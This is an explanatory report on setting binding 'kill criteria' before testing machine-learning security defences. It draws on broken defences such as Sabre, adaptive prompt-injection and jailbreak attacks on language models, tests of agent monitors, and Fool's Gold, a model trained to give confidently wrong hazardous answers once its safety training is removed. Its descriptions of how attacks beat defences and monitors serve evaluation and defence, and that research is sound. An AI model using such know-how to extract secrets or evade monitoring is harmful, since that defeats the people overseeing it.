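# Kill criteria in defence research: results set in advance that would defeat a claimed defence

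## What a kill criterion is and how a defence is scored

A kill criterion is a result, fixed before an experiment runs, that would make the researchers withdraw or narrow their claim. In machine-learning security, the claim usually concerns a defence, which is a change to a model or the system around it meant to make attacks fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, observed that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong. Kill criteria are new in this field, and most of the registered examples are preprints from 2026. Their authors host the registrations themselves, so readers depend largely on the authors for the date and the wording.

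Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads customers' emails, and attackers plant instructions in the emails to make it disclose a confidential record. A research team builds a defence that paraphrases every email before the assistant reads it. Before testing, the team writes that it will drop the defence claim if the residual rate, the attack success rate with the defence on, is above three quarters of the undefended rate. Without paraphrasing, 60 of 100 attacks succeed, which sets the threshold at 45. With paraphrasing, 52 of 100 succeed, or 87% of the undefended figure, so the team drops the claim. It instead publishes a negative benchmark note, a short paper that keeps the test and its measurements but reports that the defence did not work.

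Without the criterion, the team could have truthfully reported from the same numbers that paraphrasing cuts successful attacks by 13%.

### Scoring the defence

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In the example the goal is disclosure of the record, so an attempt that merely confuses the assistant counts as a failure. The undefended rate is the attack success rate on the same system without the defence, here 60%, and it serves as the baseline. The residual attack rate is the attack success rate that remains once the defence is in place, here 52%. If U stands for the undefended rate and R for the residual rate, the team's criterion is

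R / U > 0.75,

and the observed value is 0.52 / 0.60, or about 0.87.

A residual rate means little without its baseline. If 95 of the 100 undefended attempts had succeeded, a residual rate of 52% would have given a ratio of 0.55 and the claim would have survived. If only 5 attempts in 100 succeed against the bare assistant and 4 succeed against the defended one, the attack was too weak to reveal anything about the defence. Careful researchers therefore add a validity check, a test that the experiment must pass before anyone reads the results, to show that it could have detected a failure of the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend several tests that can serve as this check. One is to run the attack on a similar model with no defence and confirm that it succeeds. Another is to keep increasing how much the attacker may alter the input until the attack succeeds every time. If it never does,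 the attack is probably at fault, since attacks very often fail because researchers made a correctable mistake in applying them.

The same guide requires a threat model, meaning a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that if no attacker is specified, a claim that a model is "robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model itself. A kill criterion therefore applies only to attacks within the threat model. If a paper claims protection against changes of up to a certain size on one measure of distance, a successful attack under another measure is a useful finding, but it does not refute the claim.

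How much that attacker knows makes a large difference. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In the example, an attacker who knows about the paraphrasing would look for instructions that survive it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility", because researchers tuned the existing attacks against earlier defences, and those attacks may fail against a new one for accidental reasons. They cite defences that distort the mathematical signals that common attacks use to search for a harmful input. The search fails, but the harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them another way.

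An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the old attacks, so a non-adaptive attack's success rate is a floor for what a well-informed attacker could achieve. If the invented team used only off-the-shelf attempts and still saw 52 successes, the criterion is met, and an adaptive attacker could do at least as well. If those attempts had produced only 20 successes, the defence would have survived the criterion, but the team would have learned little, because an adaptive attack might succeed more often.

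Researchers who try several attacks also have to decide how to combine the results. If one method succeeds on 30 of 100 inputs and a second on a different 30, the residual rate is 30% when each method is scored separately, but 60% when scoring is by input, meaning that an input counts as lost if any method succeeds on it. With a limit of 45%, the defence would pass on the first score and fail on the second. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring by input, which better reflects an attacker who may try everything.

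A defence also has to leave the system usable. Utility cost is the loss of ordinary performance that a defence causes. An assistant that ignores all email has a residual attack rate of zero but is useless, and paraphrasing would cause a milder version of this problem if it garbled customers' order numbers. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to report accuracy on ordinary inputs and, for defences that refuse suspicious inputs, to plot how that accuracy falls as the refusals become stricter. They add that any loss of accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. A full criterion can include a ceiling on utility cost as well as the limit on attacks.

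A transform is an operation applied to an input, such as compression, paraphrase or re-encoding. In the example, the transform is the defence. Other studies use transforms as test conditions, to check whether a benefit seen on plain inputs persists after compression or re-encoding. In some, a kill criterion is met if the benefit appears for only one transform or only one model.

### The parts of a usable criterion

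The one-line criterion in the example leaves out a lot. The table gives the full criterion next to a sentence that many authors might consider sufficient.

| Part | The invented criterion, in full | "The defence should work well" |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of 100 attempts in which the assistant discloses the record | "Work" could mean fewer disclosures, fewer odd replies or more blocked emails |
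| Comparison | The same assistant under the same attack, without paraphrasing | With no baseline, any rate below 100% can pass for success |
| Threshold | A residual rate above three quarters of the undefended rate | "Well" has no number |
| Rule for uncertainty | The observed ratio decides, whatever its margin of error | Authors can blame a bad result on chance and take a good one at face value |
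| Date fixed | Before the first attempt, in a dated file | Authors can settle the meaning once they have seen the results |
| Consequence | The team drops the defence claim and publishes a negative benchmark note | Nothing follows from failure |

A kill criterion can fail because it defines the quantity to be measured too loosely. *Adversarial Passes That Killed Claims*, a personal blog post by d3banjan from April 2026, gives an example from machine learning outside security. d3banjan believed that a statistic called stable rank, which describes how widely a model's weights spread their effect over different directions, could reveal that a model had overfitted its training data. The claim was about the weights, but the statistic was computed from the model's activations, the values it computes while processing a text, which also depend on the text. The signal turned out to reflect the length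 of the texts. It disappeared when d3banjan computed the statistic from the weights themselves, which defeated the claim. A criterion that specified only "low stable rank", without saying that it had to be computed from the weights, would have missed the error.

The other claim in the same post was that training a model on human preferences changes it in directions that ordinary next-word training leaves alone. This claim had a complete comparison and threshold. The preference-trained model had to score at least 15% higher on a measure of such change, in a consistent direction across at least 80% of the layers examined. It scored 0.22 against 0.31 in one reported layer and 0.19 against 0.28 in another, and the author retracted the claim. However, d3banjan reserves the word "falsified" for results that point the opposite way, while the rule as worded would also reject a score that was 5% higher.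 Whoever writes a criterion needs to settle whether falling short of the threshold is enough to end the claim or whether the effect has to reverse.

A threshold needs a reason, and drug developers can use simulation to find one. In the project described in *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development*, the team first considered continuing only if at least 8 of 40 patients responded to the drug. The modellers then simulated the project's expected financial value under a range of other cut-offs, and the results cast doubt on the figure of eight. The three-quarters threshold in the invented example is not based on any such calculation. A defence team could set its threshold by asking what residual rate would still justify the defence's running cost and the loss of usefulness it causes.

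The ratio of 0.87 is uncertain because each run had only 100 attempts. If the runs are independent, a standard 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.68 to 1.11. This includes 0.75, so the defence might meet the target, and 1, so it might do nothing. The claim ends under the rule in the table, and also under a stricter rule that requires the whole interval to lie below 0.75. It would survive under a rule that ends it only when the whole interval lies above 0.75. With 1,000 attempts in each run and the same percentages, the interval narrows to roughly 0.80 to 0.94, and the claim ends under all three rules. Claiming that a defence has practically no effect also requires an equivalence band, a range around zero effect, fixed in advance, within which an effect counts as too small to matter.

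A date shows that a kill criterion was set in advance only if an outsider can check it. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) points to public sites such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, which time-stamp a plan when a researcher files it. A file on a researcher's own page can also have an accurate date, but it is weaker evidence.

A kill criterion must also state what happens to the claim if the criterion is met; otherwise it is only a forecast. The medical feasibility study *Breaking barriers* set specific progression criteria: at least two general practices and 20 patients recruited by the end of July 2021, at least 40% of identified patients eligible, and at least 40% of those consenting. If recruitment fell short, however, the plan was to identify barriers and consider actions. That was sensible for a study meant to find out what needed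 fixing before a larger trial. In a defence paper, the same wording would allow researchers to adjust the defence and keep the claim.

### Preregistration, registered reports and early stopping

A preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses, methods and decision rules made before the data exist, and it may or may not contain a kill criterion. van Miltenburg and colleagues reproduce the standard AsPredicted form, which covers the hypothesis, the outcome and its measurement (including any cut-off points), the conditions, the analyses, the handling of outliers and the sample size. The form has no question about what researchers will do with their claim if the hypothesis fails. A team could complete every field, see 52 successes where it had hoped for 30, report this faithfully and still call the paraphrasing a defence. Conversely, a single dated sentence can be a kill criterion even if it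 leaves most of the method open.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before researchers carry out the study. Once the reviewers accept it, the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome, provided the researchers follow the plan. According to van Miltenburg and colleagues, the chief benefit is that negative results are as likely to be published as positive ones. In 2021, they knew of no natural-language-processing journal that offered the format. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, note that writers disagree on whether a preregistration is itself peer-reviewed, and assume for their own discussion that it is. As this report uses the term, a preregistration need not be peer-reviewed, and readers should not give the self-hosted registrations of 2026 the authority of a reviewed plan.

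Unlike a kill criterion, a rule for stopping early governs whether to go on collecting data. *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees* (Ashby and Machin, 1993) gives the main grounds for ending a drug trial early as a conclusive result on the main outcome, no remaining prospect of one, or serious side effects. Stopping because there is no prospect of a useful result is called stopping for futility. Statisticians often base it on conditional power, the probability that the trial would reach a statistically significant result if it ran to its planned size. Typical rules recommend stopping when that probability, calculated on the assumption that the treatment works as well as the designers first supposed, falls below 10 to 15% (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020, *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*).

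In the email example, both rules can apply at the same point. Once the defended assistant has given way 46 times, the remaining attempts cannot bring the count back to 45, so the team could stop there to save money. That would be a stopping decision. The kill criterion requires the team to withdraw the claim, even if it completes all 100 attempts. A trial can also stop early because the treatment is plainly working, in which case the claim is not withdrawn.

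Ashby and Machin warn that investigators who stop early on a good interim result tend to stop when the estimate happens to be high, which biases the reported effect upwards. A team testing a defence makes the same error if it halts its attacks when the defence has, by chance, done unusually well. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents this.

Medical researchers have had guidance on setting stopping rules in advance for decades, but they follow it unevenly. Walter and colleagues examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility and found that 30 of them (58%) had not formally specified a rule for doing so. Two reported no interim analysis. The guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers the protocols of randomised trials, now calls for a description of any stopping guidelines and of who makes the final decision. Its worked example uses a "non-binding" futility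 boundary, which means investigators may continue a trial even if its results cross the boundary. That flexibility suits a trial, where safety findings and outside evidence also matter, but a kill criterion has to be binding because it names a result that would defeat the claim. Trials also often have a separate monitoring committee to advise on stopping, whereas researchers who propose a defence generally apply the criterion to their own work.

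### Where the term comes from

The phrase "kill criteria" is closely associated with Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, and her book *Quit* (2022). Duke argues that goals make people persist too long. In McKinsey's *What poker pro Annie Duke can teach you about quitting on time*, she describes a runner who broke her leg at mile eight of the London Marathon and still finished, and she recommends attaching a set of "unlesses" to every goal. A review of the book in Charter, a publication about work, quotes a passage in which an investor and a founder agree on what near-term success would look like and write it down as "kill criteria". Drake's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* gives the general formula: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023) gives the business example of continuing to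 develop a product unless it misses set benchmarks within two months.

Duke's formula includes a measurable state and a consequence. Its date is a deadline, but the date that matters in an experiment is when the authors fixed the rule. The formula also has no baseline or rule for handling uncertainty, which a poker player who has decided to leave after losing $2,000 doesn't need.

The idea is older than the book, and Duke may not have coined the phrase. Robert Cooper published *Stage-gate systems*, an article on managing new products, in 1990. The method of that name divides development into stages with a decision point, or gate, before each. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the product developers' association PDMA, lists "Objective Go/Kill criteria" among its features. The company Stage-Gate counts projects that nobody ever kills among the symptoms of bad governance.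 In pharmaceuticals, *Torching the Haystack* (2013) modelled a "Quick-Kill" strategy in which firms drop failing or marginal drugs early to free money for better ones. Stopping rules for trials are older still. Ashby and Machin cite a 1978 article by Pocock and concede that they are saying nothing fundamentally different.

In all these settings a kill criterion ends a project or the spending on it, whereas in defence research it ends a claim. The test, the attack data and the measured rates can remain usable after the claim is dropped, and they can be published in a negative benchmark note. That phrase is a plain description, not a recognised category of paper, and no established source for it has been found.

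## Published defences that failed when tested again

When a claimed defence had no kill criteria, other researchers usually showed only after publication that it did not work, and its authors then decided for themselves how much of the claim to give up. The cases from before 2025 are dated and mostly concern image classifiers, but they show in detail how a worthless defence can earn a good score. Researchers working on language models have since had the same problem.

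The attacks in the image studies use adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model err. Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This is roughly the reverse of the residual attack rate, so a robust accuracy of 0% means the attack succeeded on every input.

### Sabre

Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed a defence called *Sabre*, which filters each image and reconstructs it before passing it to the classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting. Nicholas Carlini, who by his own count had already broken more than 30 published defences, examined the paper in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. He points to two results in the paper's figures that no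 correct test could have produced.

One reported result was an accuracy of over 60% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, so every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey and the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square. A classifier can then only guess among the ten digits, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 10%. Carlini and colleagues had used this example of an impossible figure in their 2019 guide.

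Accuracy also went up under attack, from 83% to 94%. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack never does worse than no attack. Diallo and Patras replied that their defence removes noise from the inputs, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, if so, an "attack" that changed nothing would have been stronger than the attacks they had used.

The cause was an error in the test code. Most attacks on image classifiers follow gradients, which indicate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. Where part of a defence has no usable gradient, researchers substitute an approximate one. The code wrongly made this substitution for Sabre's filter, which misdirected the attack. Carlini reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) that correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

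Diallo and Patras responded that the code they had released was incomplete, and they published a new version with a component that the paper had never described. They said that the details were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini objected that the paper should have described the component if it was necessary. Otherwise, the defence was insecure even without it, as he had just shown.

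The new component, which rounded the inputs, also failed. This time the code left out an approximate gradient that the attack needed. Carlini changed one line and broke the defence again. The authors then told him that CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, needed a further adjustment. He wrote to them six times in six weeks and approached the programme chairs, but received neither the code for the adjustment nor a description of it. He published his findings on 6 May 2024. Revised code arrived in late May, with about 300 lines of changes that the paper did not document. Carlini disabled one line and broke the defence a third time. The paper appeared in the conference proceedings. This account of the correspondence is Carlini's own.

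A threshold on robust accuracy alone would not have prevented the overclaiming in Sabre, because the defence would have passed almost any threshold with the faulty attack in place. Sabre needed a validity check first, and the grey-square limit would have worked. If measured accuracy is above 10% when the attacker can change each pixel by 0.5, the test is broken and nobody should rely on the other results.

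A binding criterion would have mattered after the first correction. Suppose the authors had committed in advance to withdrawing the claim if the defence described in the paper fell below a stated accuracy under a correctly implemented attack. They would have had to withdraw it after Carlini's first result, and the version with the rounding step would have been a new defence needing its own test. Such a rule must allow honest repairs, since released code often contains slips, and Carlini accepts this. It can allow changes that make the code match the paper and treat any change to the method as a new claim.

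The same conference had accepted a paper with similar errors a year earlier. Its figures showed attackers succeeding only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace the picture with any other. Carlini guesses that reviewers do not realise how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples, and so are not suspicious of claims of success.

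### From image classifiers to language models

Even defences that had faced adaptive attacks turned out to be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. Almost no defence papers included adaptive testing in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, including almost all of the thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every one, and for most they reduced accuracy to that of a model with no defence, a ratio R / U of about 1 in the notation of the email example.

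The researchers who retested these defences needed no new techniques to defeat them. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Such a test looked adaptive and would have satisfied a criterion that merely required "an adaptive attack".

Several papers also reported that combining their defence with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, gave stronger protection than either part alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone. Comparing the defence only with an undefended model cannot reveal this, so the criterion also needs a comparison with the best existing defence on its own.

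Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences because reviewers had accepted them and each illustrated a different idea, and they reported on every defence they initially selected. Because the sample was not random, the result gives no failure rate for defences in general, but it shows that peer review and an adaptive test by a defence's own authors can both miss a serious flaw. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the defences' authors before publishing. One team did not reply and the others acknowledged that the attacks worked, but a private acknowledgement does not correct the published claim.

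In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences for language models. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of them, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites this result alongside an earlier 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, who tested eight defences against prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight.

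*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures how much the choice of attack matters by comparing fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which learn from each attempt. On one small open model, the highest attack success rate, averaged over several defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper also proposes its own defence, which gives its authors a reason to make the others look weak. Still, on the first model, a team that had promised to drop its claim if attack success reached 30% could have kept or lost the claim depending only on which type of attack it ran.

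The attacker's budget has a similar effect. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. The attack success rate rose from 13% to 34%, though the defence was unchanged. If a kill criterion sets a limit of 20% without fixing the number of queries, the same defence could pass or fail depending on when the attacks are stopped.

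In the April 2026 preprint *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an adaptive attacker powered by a language model tried to extract secrets from nine defence configurations in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A standard calculation would put its true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, but that calculation assumes independent attacks, and this attacker developed each round from the results of the last. The figure also covers only the attacks this attacker could devise.

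### What a low residual rate can hide

A defence can have a low residual rate because few attacks would work, or because many would work and the researchers did not find them. Let V be the share of inputs on which some attack within the threat model would succeed, and s the share of those successes that the researchers' attack finds. The measured residual rate is then

R = s × V.

In the email example, suppose the attack succeeds 12 times in 100 with paraphrasing on. The undefended rate is 60%, so the ratio is 0.2 and the claim easily passes the test. But if the attack found only a quarter of the openings, the true rate, V, is 48%. The ratio is then 0.8, and the claim should have failed. The experiment measures R, the attack's observed success rate, but gives no direct information about s, the share of openings the attack found.

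Carlini and colleagues advise also running the attack on an undefended model. This exposes an attack that is too weak or faulty to work even without a defence. It does not help when the defence merely obstructs the attack's search, because the attack then succeeds often on the undefended model and rarely on the defended one, which makes the defence look excellent.

Running more trials does not correct for a weak attack either. If a team runs the same attack on 10,000 emails, the margin of error around R shrinks but s does not change. The confidence intervals and equivalence bands in a preregistration account for chance, not for the systematic error that a weak attack introduces.

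Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. Mathematicians can reject a proof by finding one faulty step, without disproving the theorem. Critics of defences, however, have had to do the equivalent of disproving the theorem, by producing inputs that break the model. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that researchers should assume by default that a defence does not work, so that a flaw in the test is enough to set the claim aside.

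### Warning signs as rules

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of such flaws. Several are patterns in the results that a correctly run attack should hardly ever produce, so a team can write them down as rules before it starts. The guide does not attach consequences to these patterns, but a team could add the ones in the third column of the table.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | A rule fixed beforehand |
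|---|---|---|
| Attack success falls when the attacker may change the input more | Every smaller change is still allowed | Report no robustness figure until the attack is repaired |
| Accuracy stays above guessing when the attacker can erase the content | Nothing is left to classify | The same |
| An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many | The longer search should do at least as well | The same |
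| Attacks that ignore gradients do better than attacks that use them | The gradients are probably misleading | The same |
| A randomised defence resists even with its randomness switched to one fixed value | The attack should now be easier | The same |
| Doubling the number of steps still raises attack success | The search had not finished | Continue until success levels off, and apply the threshold to the final rate |
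| Random search, or attacks built on a similar model, succeed where the main attack failed | The main attack is missing known openings | Count these successes too, and end the claim if the total crosses the threshold |

The first five rows are validity checks. For example, if attack success falls as the limit rises, the team learns that its attack is faulty, but not whether its defence works. The last two rows can be used directly in a kill criterion, because each adds real successes within the threat model to the residual rate.

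A failed validity check can also end a claim if the team sets a limit on repairs. The team might state that it will publish no claim of robustness if the attack still shows any of the first five signs after a stated amount of further work. Without that statement, the team can put off fixing the faulty attack and publish the low residual rate in the meantime. *Fool's Gold*, a registered study of a defence for open-weight models, has a related requirement called attack acceptance.

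A team using these rules should say in advance how large a drop in attack success counts, because many attacks start from random points and success on 100 images might drop by one or two at a higher limit by chance. Carlini and colleagues also warn against applying their list mechanically. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", since an ineffective defence could satisfy all of them, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including a well-known version of adversarial training, failed to satisfy at least one.

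Many authors seem to have made little use of the list. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, say such guidelines are mostly neglected because they are hard to apply. As evidence they cite the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, which they date after the guide, although at least one is from 2018. Most are from 2019 or 2020, and advice that authors could ignore did not prevent the errors in them.

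### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more demanding check, which alters the defended classifier so that a successful attack certainly exists and then requires the original evaluation to find it. The procedure for one test image is as follows.

1. The tester generates two batches of random variants of the image. The variants in the near batch lie well inside the limit on how much an attacker may change. Those in the far batch lie exactly at the limit.
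2. The tester keeps every layer of the defended model except the last and passes both batches through them. This gives a list of numbers for each variant, called its features.
3. The tester trains a new last layer to tell the batches apart from their features. It should label the original image and the near variants 0, and the far variants 1. If it cannot get all of them right, the tester skips the image.
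4. Each far variant is now a known adversarial example. It is within the permitted limit, and the altered model gives it a different label from the original image.
5. The tester runs the attack from the original evaluation on the altered model and records whether it finds any input with the wrong label.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They keep the earlier layers so that anything that obstructs the attack in the real defence also obstructs it in the test. They also rescale the new last layer so that its outputs fall in the same range as the old one's, because some weak attacks fail simply when outputs are very large or very small.

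They also try random guessing, with about as many attempts as the attack makes. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find and a high score means little.

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack must fool both the classifier and the detector. For these defences, the tester plants far variants that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this test, because a detector built for the original task may seldom reject anything in the new one. A sound evaluation therefore also has to pass a second version of the test, in which the goal is reversed and the attack must find an input that the detector flags.

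Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen peer-reviewed defences, some of which were also in the 2020 set. The original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two had not yet been broken, so their result was a prediction that they could be.

Sarkar and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 60.15% for their defence, but the attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04, meaning it found the planted weakness in only 4% of cases. The code had let certain internal statistics of the model keep changing during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues froze these statistics and ran the attack for 75 steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy dropped to about 1%. Yang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 99% for their detector, but the attack used to evaluate it ignored the detector and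 scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and left accuracy below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model had predicted instead of the true label, so when the model was wrong to begin with, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this flaw because it uses an altered classifier that is always right about the original image. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the authors could not make the test harder.

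An attack can also fail the test and still be good enough to refute a defence. For four of the thirteen defences, the improved attack that broke the defence scored below 0.95. An attack can miss some openings and still find enough to defeat a claim, but an attack used to support a claim has to find nearly all of them. A team can therefore drop its claim when an attack succeeds, without testing the attack, and require the test only when the attack fails to break the defence.

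All thirteen original evaluations overstated robustness, so the results provide less evidence about how often the test would wrongly reject a sound evaluation of a defence that works. The test also assumes that a model's last layer can be retrained on its own. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to two defences with other kinds of output, but they expect this to be hard or impossible for some models and advise authors to build tests suited to their own claims.

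The test's difficulty can also be adjusted. Adding near variants makes the planted weakness harder to find, and adding far variants makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that the attack clearly beats random guessing. Researchers who want their attack to pass could relax the test a long way. A preregistration that uses the test as a binding rule could prevent this by fixing the settings, or at least the smallest acceptable gap between the attack and random guessing.

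Pintor and colleagues look for trouble in the course of the attack instead of planting a weakness. They define six automatic indicators, which register whether:

- the gradients are missing or zero;
- the model's output jumps about under tiny changes to the input;
- the attack found a successful input on the way but returned a later, unsuccessful one;
- the search was still improving when it stopped;
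- the attack beat a simplified stand-in for the model but not the model itself;
- the attack fails even with no limit on changes to the input.

The third of these was a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in how the four most widely used software libraries implemented a standard attack. Any team that used those implementations could have reported too low a residual rate without making a mistake of its own.

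Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences. Earlier evaluations had overstated the robustness of six, and the seventh used a detector. When they made the repairs that the indicators pointed to, robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% for one defence, from 67% to 9% for another and from 85% to 1% for a third. Two evaluations that they considered sound triggered no indicators. Six further models from leading venues all triggered the last indicator, so their robustness figures may be too high, although Pintor and colleagues did not break them. Several indicators have numerical cut-offs. For instance, the attack's search counts as unfinished if its last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement. A team could copy such a rule into a preregistration unchanged. Pintor and colleagues stress that triggering none of the six indicators shows only that these known faults are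 absent.

### Checks for language models

Some of these checks depend on features of image classification that language models lack. For example, an attack allowed unlimited changes to an image has to succeed, because the attacker can swap in another picture. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this check does not carry over to language models. A jailbreak, an input meant to make a model break its safety rules, may already contain any text, yet automatic attacks still often failed against undefended models. People attacking by hand did better, which suggested to Schwinn and colleagues that published robustness figures were too high.

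Automatic attackers have improved since February 2025. In the April 2026 tests described above, the adaptive attacker extracted every planted secret from three commercial models running with their default safety settings, two of them within ten rounds. A high success rate against an undefended model is therefore easier to reach than it was, at least for extracting secrets, but it still doesn't show that the same attack works against a particular defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a re-examination of one published jailbreak defence, describes how another, Circuit Breakers, was broken. Two researchers made three changes to the attack used in the original Circuit Breakers evaluation and reached a 100% attack success rate on both released models.

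Success is also harder to recognise in free text than in a digit label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Some judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, which inflates the measured attack success rate. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model, which lowers the rate. A defence that uses the same judge to block replies will score perfectly, because it blocks every reply the judge would count as harmful. A kill criterion for a language-model defence therefore has to name a judge that is independent of the defence. The email example avoids the problem because whether a particular record was disclosed is a matter of fact.

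The team with the email assistant could also test its attack on a planted weakness. The 2019 guide recommended trying new attacks on models deliberately built to be insecure. The team could train a copy of the assistant, including the paraphrasing, to disclose the record in response to some class of request, and require the attack to find such a request. Like Zimmermann and colleagues, the team would have to decide how hard the weakness should be to find. Any attack will pass if the class is broad, and even an excellent attack will fail if the class is a single odd phrase.

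Some authors in 2026 have begun to state in advance what a result would mean. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing monitors that check an AI agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the monitor's policy, and the tester compares the agent's usefulness with that of an undefended agent. The newer defences count as better than earlier ones if attack success stays near zero under a strong, optimised attack. If they fail as the earlier ones did, the reported figures "are not measuring security". This comes close to a kill criterion, but it doesn't set a number for "near zero". It also needs a test of the attack's strength, because otherwise a defender could credit the monitor when the attack failed because it was weak.

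*RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training models to resist prompt injection, and claims robustness only against fixed attacks chosen without reference to the model. The researchers also tried an adaptive tool, but it received no signal that would let it tell better attempts from worse ones, and the search failed. The paper states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness, leaves these runs out of its results and calls robustness to adaptive attack an open question. Other teams could commit to the same rule by writing, before the first run, that the failure of an attack which cannot learn from its attempts will not count in the defence's favour.

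## A defence for open-weight models judged against registered thresholds

The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair a weak defence after release, as a company that runs an email assistant on its own computers can. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that developers publish such a model as a downloadable file, which anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute, and which nobody can recall. People who have the file can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Rambhatla, who directs a machine-learning laboratory in Canada, warns in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the potential consequences grow as the models become more powerful.

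In *Fool's Gold*, a preprint from Microsoft Azure, Russinovich (2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's safety training. Before release, he therefore trains the model to behave as usual while its safety training is in place, but to give confident, detailed and wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone has removed it. Some answers will still be right, but an attacker who lacks independent knowledge of the subject can't tell which ones to trust.

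### A measure on which high is good

The paper's main measure is the fatal-flaw rate, which is the share of the attacked model's answers to hazardous requests that contain a fatal flaw. An answer has a fatal flaw if following it as written would fail and a layperson would not know why. Unlike a high attack success rate, a high fatal-flaw rate means that the defence is working.

The usual classifier for scoring attacks checks only whether the model complied, so it would count nearly every attack on the defended models as a success, because they do answer. A language model asked to rate whole answers did no better at telling false answers from true ones, giving the false ones an average score of 8.36 out of 10 and the true ones 8.30. Russinovich therefore has the judge, a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, pick out three to seven critical elements in each answer and check them one at a time.

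If the attacker's goal is a working answer, the residual attack rate is roughly 1 minus the fatal-flaw rate. If 90 of 100 answers have fatal flaws, the attacker has at most 10 usable ones. The number may be lower, since an answer without a fatal flaw can still be a refusal or too vague to use.

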